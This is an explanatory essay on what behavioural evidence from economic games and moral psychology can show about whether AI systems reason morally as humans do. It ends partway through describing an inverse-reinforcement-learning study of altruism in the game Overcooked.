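# What behaviour can and cannot show about whether AI systems reason morally as humans do

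## What it would mean for an AI system to replicate human moral reasoning

Researchers who want to know whether AI systems have taken on human values often borrow tests that psychologists and economists built for people. They have a system divide money, cooperate with a partner or judge a moral dilemma, then compare its responses with human ones. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. Others are agents, programs that learn to act in a game or other simulated setting. When the responses are similar, some researchers conclude that the system has learned a human value, or even that it reasons morally as people do.

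Take a program that plays the dictator game, an experiment in which one player receives £10 and decides how much of it to hand to a stranger, who has no say in the matter. Suppose that over many rounds the program gives away £3 on average, that people in the same experiment also give £3 on average, and that an observer says the program has learned altruism. The observer could mean any of five things:

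1. The program's choices match people's on average.
2. Its choices fit a reward that gives weight to others.
3. That weight carries over to new situations.
4. Morally relevant considerations drive the choices.
5. The process behind the choices is like the human one.

### Five claims about one gift

A program can easily match the human average of £3 by handing over £3 every time. It can also do so by giving away the whole £10 in three rounds out of ten and nothing in the rest, though perhaps no person in the experiment behaved like that.

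Saying that the choices fit a reward describes their pattern. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and an agent acts to make that number as high as it can. If the reward is simply the money the player keeps, the player does best by giving nothing. If the stranger's money counts too, giving something may be best, and the rule also predicts what the program will do when the pot grows or when giving becomes more expensive. Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward and the agent learns by trial and error how to earn a lot of it. Researchers have applied IRL, for instance, to people's play in the video game Overcooked.

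The £3 gift shows how this works. Let the reward be the logarithm of the player's own money plus *w* times the logarithm of the stranger's, so that each further pound counts for less than the one before. Giving £3 out of £10 is then the best choice when *w* is 3/7, and one could report that the program values a stranger's money a little under half as much as its own. But a quite different reward fits the same gift. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simplified formula from the economics of social norms, in which a player who gives less than the norm pays a psychological cost:

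*u* = *x* − γ(*c* − *c\**)²

Here *x* is the money the player keeps, *c* the amount given, *c\** the amount the norm prescribes and γ the strength of the player's desire to follow it. Once the gift reaches the norm, the penalty disappears. If the norm is an equal split of £5 and γ is 0.25, giving nothing scores 10 − 6.25 = 3.75, giving £5 scores 5, and giving £3 scores 7 − 1 = 6, the highest possible score. The formula does not include the stranger's welfare. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) explored the idea that people give in such experiments because they obey norms they bring into the laboratory, so "altruism" may be the wrong word even for the human players.

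Economists' vocabulary can hide the difference between what someone chooses and why. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, defines "preferences" as the choices people make and "social preferences" as the way people rank different divisions of money or goods. A program that reliably gives £3 has a social preference in that sense, regardless of why it gives that amount.

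A reward that fits one game may not fit anything else. Claiming that the weight it places on others carries over means predicting behaviour in cases outside the data, such as a larger pot, a different partner, or a task that does not look like a game. People's generosity does not carry over easily. Pollock reports in *Experimental Games*, a set of notes on the literature, that transfers drop to almost zero when dictators may take money from the other player as well as give it. A program that kept giving £3 under the changed rules would match people worse because its generosity would be more consistent than theirs.

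Even generosity that carries over can depend on the wrong thing. The program might give whenever its instructions contain the word "share", and since people tend to use that word where sharing is appropriate, it would seem kind in most settings. If morally relevant considerations drive the choice, the gift should depend on facts such as the stranger's need or whether the player had to work for the money. Niszczota and Antoniou note that senders who earned the money may see the recipient as less deserving. Researchers call responding to such considerations moral competence, as distinct from mere moral performance, and they call the difficulty of telling competence from an imitation the facsimile problem.

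Finally, a program could respond to need and desert exactly as it should and still do so in a way no human does, such as by looking up a score for each consideration in a table and adding the scores. Taken literally, the claim that a system "reasons morally as humans do" is about how it gets from the considerations to a choice. Assessing that claim requires some account of how people do this.

### A right act without a moral reason

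*Modern Moral Psychology* (Malle and Robbins, 2025) distinguishes moral behaviour from moral judgement. Moral behaviour covers what an agent does, including negligence and other unintended acts, while a moral judgement appraises an event, an act or a person in the light of norms. In a dictator game, for example, giving away £3 of £10 is behaviour, and calling it mean to keep the other £7 is a judgement. Both draw on the same norms and on similar information, but different processes underlie them, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. An LLM might condemn selfish dictators in a questionnaire but keep all £10 when it plays the game itself.

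Moral reasoning is distinct from moral action and judgment, since people can act or judge without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes it as responsible thinking about what one ought to do. The reasoner tries to reach a well-supported answer to a definite question by assessing the reasons. The entry borrows a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied Paris asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or to leave and join the Free French in England. The student saw that these two claims on him conflicted, but this does not show that he was reasoning about what to do, and Sartre himself doubted that reasoning could settle such a question. If the student had stayed at home, an observer could not have told whether he had weighed the two claims first.

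Philosophers have long distinguished doing the right thing from doing it for a moral reason. In the philosopher Velleman's retelling of an example from Immanuel Kant, one shopkeeper gives correct change because honesty attracts customers. Another would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. A customer counting the change sees no difference between them. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant held that a morally good act must be done for the sake of the moral law, because otherwise its conformity to the law is "only contingent and precarious". He argued that a motive that is not moral will sometimes produce acts that conform to the law, but will more often produce acts that violate it.

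One can accept this point without accepting all of Kant's view. Kant claims that doing one's duty has a special value when one would rather not. Velleman calls this one of the book's most puzzling claims, and many readers will think well of a shopkeeper who is honest because he is fond of his customers. The worry that matters for judging AI systems is about reliability. A shopkeeper who cares only for trade has no reason to be honest with a tourist who will never come back, and a hundred fair transactions with regulars do not reveal this. Nor does the £3 gift reveal the reason behind it until someone changes the circumstances.

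### What people do when they judge

Psychologists disagree about how people arrive at moral judgements, and the disagreement bears directly on what a machine would have to copy.

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work shaped the field in the later twentieth century, held that conscious reasoning makes the decision and that feelings are at most an input to it. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued nearly the reverse. In his best-known example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, but then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer, though the story makes clear that they do not. Many end up saying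 that they cannot explain why it was wrong but just know that it was.

Haidt proposed that a quick intuition causes the moral judgement and that reasoning comes afterwards, when somebody asks for it, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. He allowed that reasoning can also shape judgements. People influence one another's intuitions by arguing, sometimes acquire a new intuition by imagining themselves in another's place, and in rare cases argue themselves out of a weak intuition by logic alone. He presented the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on topics other than morality.

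If Haidt is right, a system that searched the story of Julie and Mark for harm, found none and concluded that they did nothing wrong might be reasoning rather well, but hardly anyone reasons that way. A system that replicated human moral judgment would condemn them first and look for reasons afterwards, so its explanation would be weak evidence of what had produced the verdict. Haidt also lists reasoning as independent of its platform, meaning that any rule-following organism or machine could run it, whereas intuition depends on the brain and body that house it. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to reproduce human morality in software, because on his account reasoning contributes little to moral judgment. However, he also describes intuition as pattern matching by parallel distributed processing, which is a fair description of a neural network, so his list does not settle whether a machine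 could have it.

In Joshua Greene's theory, both kinds of process regularly shape moral judgment. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral brain to a camera with efficient but inflexible automatic settings and a flexible but inefficient manual mode. Greene and Young (2020) explain the theory with two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy bystander off a footbridge onto the track to stop the trolley. Most people disapprove of pushing the bystander. On this account, the thought of pushing someone triggers a strong emotional response that usually overrides the reasoning that it is better to lose one life than five,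 while the thought of hitting the switch triggers a weaker response.

The more persuasive evidence comes from people in whom one of the processes has changed. In the hardest cases, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region through which feelings influence decisions, favour sacrificing one person for several up to five times as often as other people. Citalopram, an antidepressant that heightens emotional reactivity in the short term, makes people less willing to approve such sacrifices, and the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam makes them more willing. The brain scans are harder to interpret. Greene's first study, in 2001, found that dilemmas like the footbridge case raised activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion. Greene and Young now think that this activity reflects the effort of imagining a scene.

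Greene's theory links automatic processing to judgements about rights or duties, and controlled processing to judgements about the greater good. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, rejects this central part of the theory. He argues that the deliberation Greene took for utilitarian reasoning is probably a different kind of reasoning that fits badly with utilitarianism. Greene and Young reply by citing later work in which judgements for the greater good reflected both less concern about causing harm and more concern for the number of people saved.

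To replicate the process Greene describes, an AI system would need two ways of reaching a verdict that can conflict, and a way to weigh them against each other. An LLM that approves of the switch and disapproves of the push has reproduced the human verdicts, but a single process could do that after training on text full of trolley problems. To show that there are two processes, researchers would have to weaken one and see the verdicts move in the predicted direction, as they do in the patients. Greene and Young doubt that the brain has a moral module that engineers could copy. They describe general systems for valuing outcomes, representing other minds and controlling thought, which people apply to problems they call moral.

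May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, defends the role of reasoning in moral judgment, partly by counting unconscious inference as reasoning. For example, a viewer of a film's opening scenes works out that two characters are a couple who have just had a fight, without deliberately going through the steps. May thinks that moral intuitions arise in the same way, from quick inferences about how much harm an act caused and how involved the agent was, which includes whether the agent acted or merely failed to act, meant the harm, or used it as a means to an end. He cites a meta-analysis of over 100 studies, with more than 24,000 participants, which found that using harm as a means has a small but real effect on moral judgments.

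May also disputes the evidence that emotion influences moral judgment. In one well-known experiment, people who breathed in a foul smell judged incest more harshly than others did, but meta-analyses suggest that such effects are tiny or perhaps nonexistent. He is similarly unimpressed by the finding that the order of presentation changes people's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this as a serious lapse that affects even professional philosophers, but May cites a meta-analysis in which the great majority of moral beliefs did not change with order.

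May's account is the most favourable of these to a machine. On his view, a system that drew the right inferences about harm and involvement, and whose verdicts depended on them, would have replicated most of what matters in human moral reasoning, even if it felt nothing like guilt. It might not have replicated everything, because May thinks that slight feelings help people make these inferences. Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious activity of which the reasoner is aware. On his definition, saying that an LLM reasons morally implies that it is conscious, which no pattern of gifts in a dictator game could establish. May's definition is broader, so experiments can provide at least some evidence about whether a system meets it.

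The best-supported view for now is that human moral judgement mixes reasoned and unreasoned processes in unknown proportions. Malle and Robbins report that over the past decade several scholars have cast doubt on the picture of moral judgement as mostly unreasoned and have produced new evidence that reasoning matters. *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* (May and Kumar, 2018) concludes that reasoning and emotion both influence judgement and that the importance of emotion remains an open question. Butterfill, in lectures on moral psychology for 2025–26, infers from cases like Julie and Mark that some moral judgements do not come from reasoning, but not that reasoning generally fails to influence them. Anyone who claims that an AI system shares the human process therefore has to say which process they mean.

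### The rules of the games

Much of the behavioural evidence comes from five economic games, which are experiments with fixed rules and payoffs in which a player's choices also affect others. Economists usually start by predicting what a player who cares only about money would do, then look at how far real players depart from that prediction. The sums below are illustrative.

- In the dictator game one player divides £10 with another, who can only accept the result. A gift of £3 leaves them with £7 and £3, and a player who cares only about money gives nothing.
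- In the ultimatum game a proposer offers a division of £10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the offer is £2, acceptance leaves them with £8 and £2 and rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money takes any offer above zero, yet people often turn down offers they think unfair.
- In the trust game, which Pollock sets out step by step, the first player has £10 and sends some of it, say £5, to the second. The experimenter triples this to £15, and the second player decides how much to send back. If that is £7, they finish with £12 and £8; a first player who expects nothing back sends nothing.
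- In the public goods game four players with £10 each decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all of them put in everything, each leaves with £20. A player who puts in nothing while the other three put in everything leaves with £25, and the others with £15.
- In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. They get £6 each if both cooperate and £2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets £10 and the partner nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the partner does, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

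## Checking what people's choices in economic games measure

Real players depart from the money-only prediction in all five games, and researchers often read the gap as evidence of altruism, fairness or reciprocity. If they are right, an AI system that gives as people do has at least behaved outwardly as someone who cares about others would. But people may give because they feel watched, or contribute because they have misread the rules. In that case, even a system that matches them exactly has not copied altruistic behaviour. So researchers need to check what people's choices measure before comparing an LLM's choices with them.

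### Giving, and what happens when players can also take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, traces the dictator game's use in economics to 1986, when Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave students a hypothetical choice to split $20 equally with another student or keep $18 and leave $2. Three-quarters chose the equal split. Forsythe and colleagues later used real money and let players choose from a range of amounts, and players gave about a fifth of the pot on average. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 25 years of such experiments and found that players gave about 28% on average. Over a third gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and only a few gave everything.

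List doubted that these gifts reveal concern for the person who receives them. He seated students at the University of Maryland in two rooms and gave everyone $5. Each dictator got another $5 and could pass any part of it, in steps of 50 cents, to an unknown person in the other room. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the other person, and a third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone in that version had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Nobody took part in more than one version.

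| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A minus sign means that the dictators took money on average.

These results are hard to explain if dictators care about how the money is finally divided. Someone who gives $1 in the first version finishes with $9 and leaves the stranger with $6. If she gives because she dislikes being so far ahead, she should still give $1 in the second version, since the new option would put her further ahead, with $11 to the stranger's $4. The models of fairness that economists most often used at the time therefore predict no change in giving, but adding the option to take $1 halved the share of people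 who gave.

Selfishness alone does not explain the results either. Some dictators who could have taken the full $5 left part of it. When both sides had earned their money, two-thirds of the dictators gave none of their own but also took none of the other person's.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?*, reported an earlier experiment with a similar result. In one version, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take made them less willing to give. He thought that giving was more likely to be a product of the experimental setting than a sign of concern for others. Engel's meta-analysis seemed to count against both studies, because it found no statistically significant effect of a take option. But Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated his analysis and found his other results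 robust, but found that the take option reduced giving by a large and statistically significant amount.

### Why a dictator might give

The most familiar explanation is altruism, where the dictator gives because the stranger will be better off. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explored another, that dictators follow a norm about what someone in their position should do. Dictators may also want to look good, to others or to themselves. Or they may give to oblige the experimenter, who they guess hopes to see some generosity.

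List's own account draws on the second and third of these. In the standard game, a person in authority hands the dictator some money and asks whether she would like to share it. Giving nothing is the most selfish thing she can do, so even a small gift keeps her from being entirely selfish. When she can also take the stranger's money, giving nothing is no longer the most selfish choice, so she can keep her whole $10 and still think well of herself. List says that his experiment cannot identify the mechanism. His results also fit the explanation about the experimenter, since a participant who sees an option to take money may form a new idea of what the study is about.

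Experiments on being watched offer some support for the idea that people give in order to look good. Nettle et al. (2013) had 118 people play the dictator game, some of them in front of a picture of watching eyes. More people gave something when the eyes were there, but the average gift did not rise. Nettle and his co-authors found the same pattern when they combined seven studies with 887 participants in total. This is roughly what one would expect if people want to avoid giving nothing but do not much mind how little they give. However, earlier attempts to replicate the eyes effect had produced mixed results.

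Anonymity also affects how much dictators give. List cites work by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which dictators who were anonymous and read neutrally worded instructions behaved almost as pure selfishness predicts. In other experiments, dictators gave much more when the wording was less neutral or when they learned something about the recipient. The wording effect looks like norm-following or obligingness. The effect of information about the recipient is harder to interpret, because an altruist would also give more to someone she knew to be in need.

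Some players may still be altruistic, since one dictator in ten gave money away even when they could have taken $5 instead. Even so, these results rule out treating the average gift as a direct measure of how much people value a stranger's welfare.

Some of these explanations have more to do with morality than others. A dictator who gives because she believes sharing is right has a moral reason, even if she feels nothing for the stranger. One who gives to avoid embarrassment is more like Kant's first shopkeeper, who is honest only while his customers are watching.

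### Contributing to a machine

In a public goods game, people may also contribute by mistake. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, describe two kinds of explanation for contributions. One is social motives, such as altruism and reciprocity. The other is confusion, meaning that people make errors or do not understand which choice pays best.

One way to tell the two apart is to keep participants from knowing that their choices affect other people. Burton-Chellew and West (2013) had 236 people play a public goods game and a "black box" game, for 20 rounds each. In the second, participants put money into a box and got some back, without learning that their payments benefited anyone. They put in about as much as people contributed in the ordinary game. When the researchers gave players of the ordinary game extra information about how contributions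 helped the others, contributions fell. If players had been contributing in order to help, this information should have raised contributions.

In later experiments, researchers told people that they were playing with computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports results for 845 participants in Lausanne, most of them under 26. They played in groups of four with 20 units each. Every unit that a player put into the pot paid 0.4 units to each member of the group, so contributing one unit cost the player 0.6 whatever the others did, and gave the other three 1.2 between them. Each participant filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 units. Economists call this the strategy method. They call people whose answers rise with the others' contributions "conditional cooperators",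 and have usually taken them to be motivated by fairness.

Each participant completed the table once for human groupmates and once for computers. The instructions explained that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Before starting, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with the computer. Contributing nothing in the computer version was therefore the best choice for anyone who wanted to earn money or to help people.

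Only 17% did so. The average contribution was 6.8 units with humans and 6.0 with computers, so people gave computers 89% as much. About 76% of participants were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69% were with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and contributed nothing to computers, as a fair-minded player who understood the game should. When the boxes in the table started at zero, so that contributing to a computer took effort as well as money, 70% of the people who saw that version still contributed something.

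People who contribute to a computer cannot be doing so to benefit it or to make earnings more equal. If they contribute almost as much to computers as to humans, then most of what they give to humans may not come from concern for others either. On the simplest reading, concern for the other players explains the difference of 0.8 units, and something else explains the remaining 6. An AI system that learned to reproduce the full 6.8 units would in large part have learned a common misunderstanding of the rules.

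That subtraction assumes that whatever leads people to give to the computers affects them just as strongly when they face other people, which may not be true. People may cooperate out of a habit so ingrained that it carries over to machines, or they may not have believed that the computers were computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* points out that both possibilities also undermine the usual reading. If habit can lead people to cooperate with a machine, it can also lead them to cooperate with an anonymous stranger they will never meet, and a participant who distrusts the instructions may suspect that the "people" are really software. The 7% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because only participants who gave the computers nothing in every row of the table were counted as fair-minded, which excludes someone who gave people ten units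 and computers one.

Contributions in public-goods games usually start fairly high and then decline over several rounds. One explanation is that fair-minded players lose patience with selfish ones. The other is that confused players gradually learn that contributing loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated these explanations by varying what 616 players saw after each round. Most experiments show players both what the others did and what they themselves earned. When the researchers showed these separately, the decline came mainly from players seeing their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found that the learning explanation also better fit data from 237 published games.

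### The case for the defence

Economists who study social preferences have not accepted this. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, replied that evidence from different versions of the games, from different cultures and from the brain supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this more directly by telling some players which strategy would earn the individual the most and which would earn the group the most. If players contributed because they didn't know those strategies, the information should have reduced contributions, but it had no statistically significant effect.

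Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to pass a quiz before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in another still misunderstood the game by the team's own measure. They concluded that social preferences matter a great deal when people play with other people, and that social norms may be the main reason people contribute when playing with computers.

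This conclusion depends on what counts as understanding. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) compare two questions. Wang's team asked participants how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units. Earlier researchers had asked whether the amount a player should contribute to maximise earnings depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because contributing nothing always earns the player the most. But 74% of the participants in Wang's second study got the earlier question wrong, even after passing the quiz. Some may have answered correctly for the single case and still thought that their own contribution could influence the others in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger experiment, with 2,042 participants, in which about 40%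 failed a question like Wang's after passing several quiz questions.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) raised a separate problem in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. Wang's team credited their thorough quiz with removing the confusion, but they had no comparison group that received the shorter instructions of earlier studies. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answered that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it does not help much with older datasets, where confusion has already affected the results.

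Another kind of experiment suggests that people distinguish humans from machines when it is clear who benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* varied what happened to the money that a machine partner earned. When nobody received it, or when it went to the machine itself, social preferences mostly vanished, and only a small fraction of people gave up money for their partner. This seems to conflict with the 83% in Lausanne who paid the computers. A plausible explanation is that many people care whether a person gains, but the payoffs in a public goods game are too opaque for them to tell whether one does. If so, contributions in that game are a poor measure of that concern.

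### Conduct outside the laboratory

List was puzzled that students all over the world send anonymous cash gifts to strangers in laboratories, when hardly anyone does so elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, proposed a simple model of the difference. The value a person places on an action *a* has two parts:

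*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

*W* is the value of the money, which depends on the action and on the stakes *v*. *M* is the moral value of the action, positive or negative, which also depends on the norms *n* that apply and on how closely others scrutinise the choice, *s*. Norms and scrutiny are unusual in a laboratory, because participants know that researchers will record and study what they do. A gift of $3 therefore shows how *M* and *W* balance under those conditions, but not how they would balance in a shop, where no researcher is recording the choice.

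List's experiment gives some evidence about *M*. A dictator takes the stranger's money only if it is worth more to her than the moral cost of taking it. Nearly twice as many people took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the only amount they could take. If the moral cost is the same whatever the amount, it must be between $1 and $5 for many players.

Levitt and List also describe an earlier study in which List observed sports-card dealers. In a laboratory setting, dealers who received a generous price supplied better cards in return. The same dealers did this much less in their own market, where they faced less scrutiny and customers could not easily check the quality of the cards.

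In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) systematically compared people's choices in games with their behaviour elsewhere. They had participants play a range of games, observed how the same people responded to real requests for help or donations, and asked them about their past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both the observed and the reported behaviour poorly. They also reviewed earlier studies, which give little reason to think that games predict social behaviour well. The weak relationship may be partly due to the field measures, since whether someone helps a stranger on a given afternoon depends on mood and hurry as well as character. Still, there is little evidence that giving in a game is a sign of general kindness.

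List observes that people also follow norms outside the laboratory. If we happen to be next to an old lady who is trying to cross the street, for example, we tend to do what the norms require. The dictator game may resemble that situation more than it resembles ordinary economic life. This affects the third of the five claims, that the weight on others carries over to new situations. If a human score does not predict what a person will do in other situations, matching that score gives no reason to expect an AI system to behave well in them.

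### The same game in different cultures

The meaning of a choice depends on what the players think they are doing. In *The Influence of Cultural Framing on Play in the Trust Game*, Cronk (2007) had Maasai men in Kenya play the trust game. He explained the rules to all of them and told only some that it was an *osotua* game. The word literally means "umbilical cord", and the Maasai use it for a lasting relationship in which partners may ask each other for help when in need.

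With the osotua label, both players sent less, and the first players expected less back. Cronk's explanation is that osotua partners give what the other needs, and show respect by asking for no more than that. Without the label, the game looked like an investment, in which sending little suggests a lack of trust, but with the label, sending little could express restraint between people who trust each other completely. An observer who used the amounts sent to measure trust would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

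Choices in these games also vary widely between cultures. Henrich and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% of the pot among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people made offers of more than half and others rejected those offers, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation. Orma herders in Kenya recognised the public goods game as *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for projects such as a school.

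Purely selfish play was not the norm in any of the 15 societies, which supports Camerer's appeal to evidence from other cultures. But local customs also explain much of what people did. Offers were higher where people depended more on markets and where daily work required more cooperation. *Social preferences across different populations*, which compares results from the ultimatum and dictator games, notes an apparent conflict with Engel, who found that dictators share more in less developed countries. The different measures may explain the conflict, since a country's level of development is a poor guide to how often a particular village trades. Either way, there is no single human level of generosity for an AI system to match.

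### A preference for doing what is right

The evidence so far counts against reading gifts as altruism, but the games may still measure something moral. The strongest argument that they do comes from Capraro and Rand's *Do the Right Thing* (2018). Economists who explain generosity by social preferences usually assume that people want equal outcomes or efficient ones, meaning a larger total. Capraro and Rand designed a "trade-off game" in which the player chooses between giving everyone the same amount and giving unequal amounts that add up to more.

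They then changed only the labels, presenting the equal option as morally right to some participants and the efficient option as morally right to others. The same participants also played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. Those who chose the option labelled as moral, whether it was the equal or the efficient one, were more generous and cooperative in these other games. If generous dictators were people who love equality, they should have chosen the equal option under either label.

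Generous players, then, shared a readiness to do whatever the situation presented as right. Capraro and Rand call this a general preference for moral behaviour. It helps explain several results that are puzzling if one considers only money. In List's experiment, the payoffs from giving did not change when taking became possible, but decency may no longer have required giving. Taking money was worse when it had been earned, and fewer people did it. Cronk's players gave less when a word reminded them of a relationship in which restraint is a virtue.

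One weakness is that the experimenters supplied the label. A participant who likes to please them would pick the option with the approving label and also give money in the dictator game, without any moral conviction. The experiment shows that a single disposition connects the games, but telling whether it is conscience or compliance requires evidence from settings where nobody has hinted at the answer. Even someone who prefers to do right can take the answer from a label without working out what is right, which is where moral reasoning begins.

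To share the preference that Capraro and Rand describe, an AI system would have to respond to what makes an act right in each version of a game. A program that only gives a fixed weight to other people's money cannot do this.

### Questions to ask of a human dataset

Before comparing an AI system with human players, a reader can ask the following about the humans.

- **Who played?** Many participants are students in rich countries. Even a sample's balance of men and women affects its average: Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, combined 15,016 individual decisions from 53 studies of the dictator game and found that women gave about four percentage points more.
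- **What else could they have done?** An average gift from a game without a take option describes behaviour under that menu. The same people might give nothing under a slightly longer one.
- **Was the money real, and where did it come from?** Hypothetical money, a windfall and wages can each produce a different level of generosity.
- **Did they understand the payoffs?** A quiz score is useful only if the questions cover the likely mistakes. It helps to know how the same people played when no other person could benefit. The question also applies to the people whose play in Overcooked serves as evidence of altruism, since a player can help a partner without meaning to.
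- **What did the instructions suggest, and who could see the choice?** Words such as "share" or "fair" may produce the behaviour that the researchers later report.
- **Which round do the data come from?** First-round contributions include more beginners' errors, while later ones also reflect learning and reactions to the other players.
- **Are the individual choices available?** As with the £3 gift, an average can hide very different players.
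- **Did anyone check the choices against other conduct?** Without a record of what the same people did outside the game, "generous" describes how they played that day.

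## Checking what can be inferred about values from choices: the Overcooked study

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people value from their choices in a game. They recorded two groups of Americans playing a version of Overcooked, estimated a reward function for each group and trained AI agents to maximise it. They concluded that an agent can acquire the altruistic characteristics of a group's average behaviour and generalise them to new situations. This argues for the second of the five claims, that the choices fit a reward that gives weight to others, and the third, that this weight carries over to new situations.

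### The kitchen and the players

Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen for rounds of 60 seconds. To earn 10 points, a chef has to put three onions in a pot, fetch a bowl, fill it with soup and deliver it. The left-hand chef has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef has to walk much further for each one. The researchers call a square between the two halves the cooperation bridge. If the left-hand chef leaves an onion there, the right-hand chef can skip the long walk, but the left-hand chef has less time to make soup.

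Each participant played the left-hand chef in Round 1, the right-hand chef in Round 2 and the left-hand chef again in Round 3. The partner was always a bot, though participants did not know this. In Rounds 1 and 3, an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge as a call for help whenever the bot walked past empty-handed. In Round 2, when participants had the worse position, a random half played with a bot that left onions on the bridge, and the rest played with a bot that never did. Everyone received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so sharing reduced their points but not their pay.

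The researchers recruited 190 people who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, all living in the United States. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino Americans as more collectivist. In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21).

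That difference is small compared with the variation within each group. Dividing it by the pooled standard deviation, about 0.24, gives an effect size of roughly 0.4. An earlier version of the article, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports 0.40 and adds that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variation in sharing. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, the two curves would overlap by about 84%, and a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time. These two percentages are only a guide, because the standard deviations are larger than the averages and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so the real distributions must be lopsided.

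The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women in this game, but Oliveira and colleagues describe the gender effect both as about 10% and as double the effect of cultural group, which leaves its size unclear. If men share 0.1 more onions per soup than women from the same group, gender balance accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the groups. If they share 0.2 more, it accounts for about half. The researchers report that Latino participants still shared significantly more after they controlled for gender, age and political orientation. Gender alone therefore does not explain the gap, but the raw figures probably overstate the effect of culture.

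The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1. People the bot had helped in Round 2 shared much more in Round 3 than in Round 1, while the others shared about as much as before.

### How the algorithm turns play into a reward

The researchers used only Round 1 to train their agents. The procedure works as follows.

1. The researchers cut each participant's play into traces. A trace starts when the player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it on the bridge or in the pot. This produced 2,958 traces, of which 476 counted as altruistic because the onion went to the bridge. From these they made four training sets: Latino, White, altruistic and non-altruistic.
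2. They described each moment with 18 numbers. Six give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four give the direction the chef is facing, and another four show whether the chef is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. The last four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef has an onion and whether the other chef has one.
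3. A small neural network serves as the reward function and turns these 18 numbers into a reward. Its first rewards are guesses.
4. The researchers train an agent on this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.
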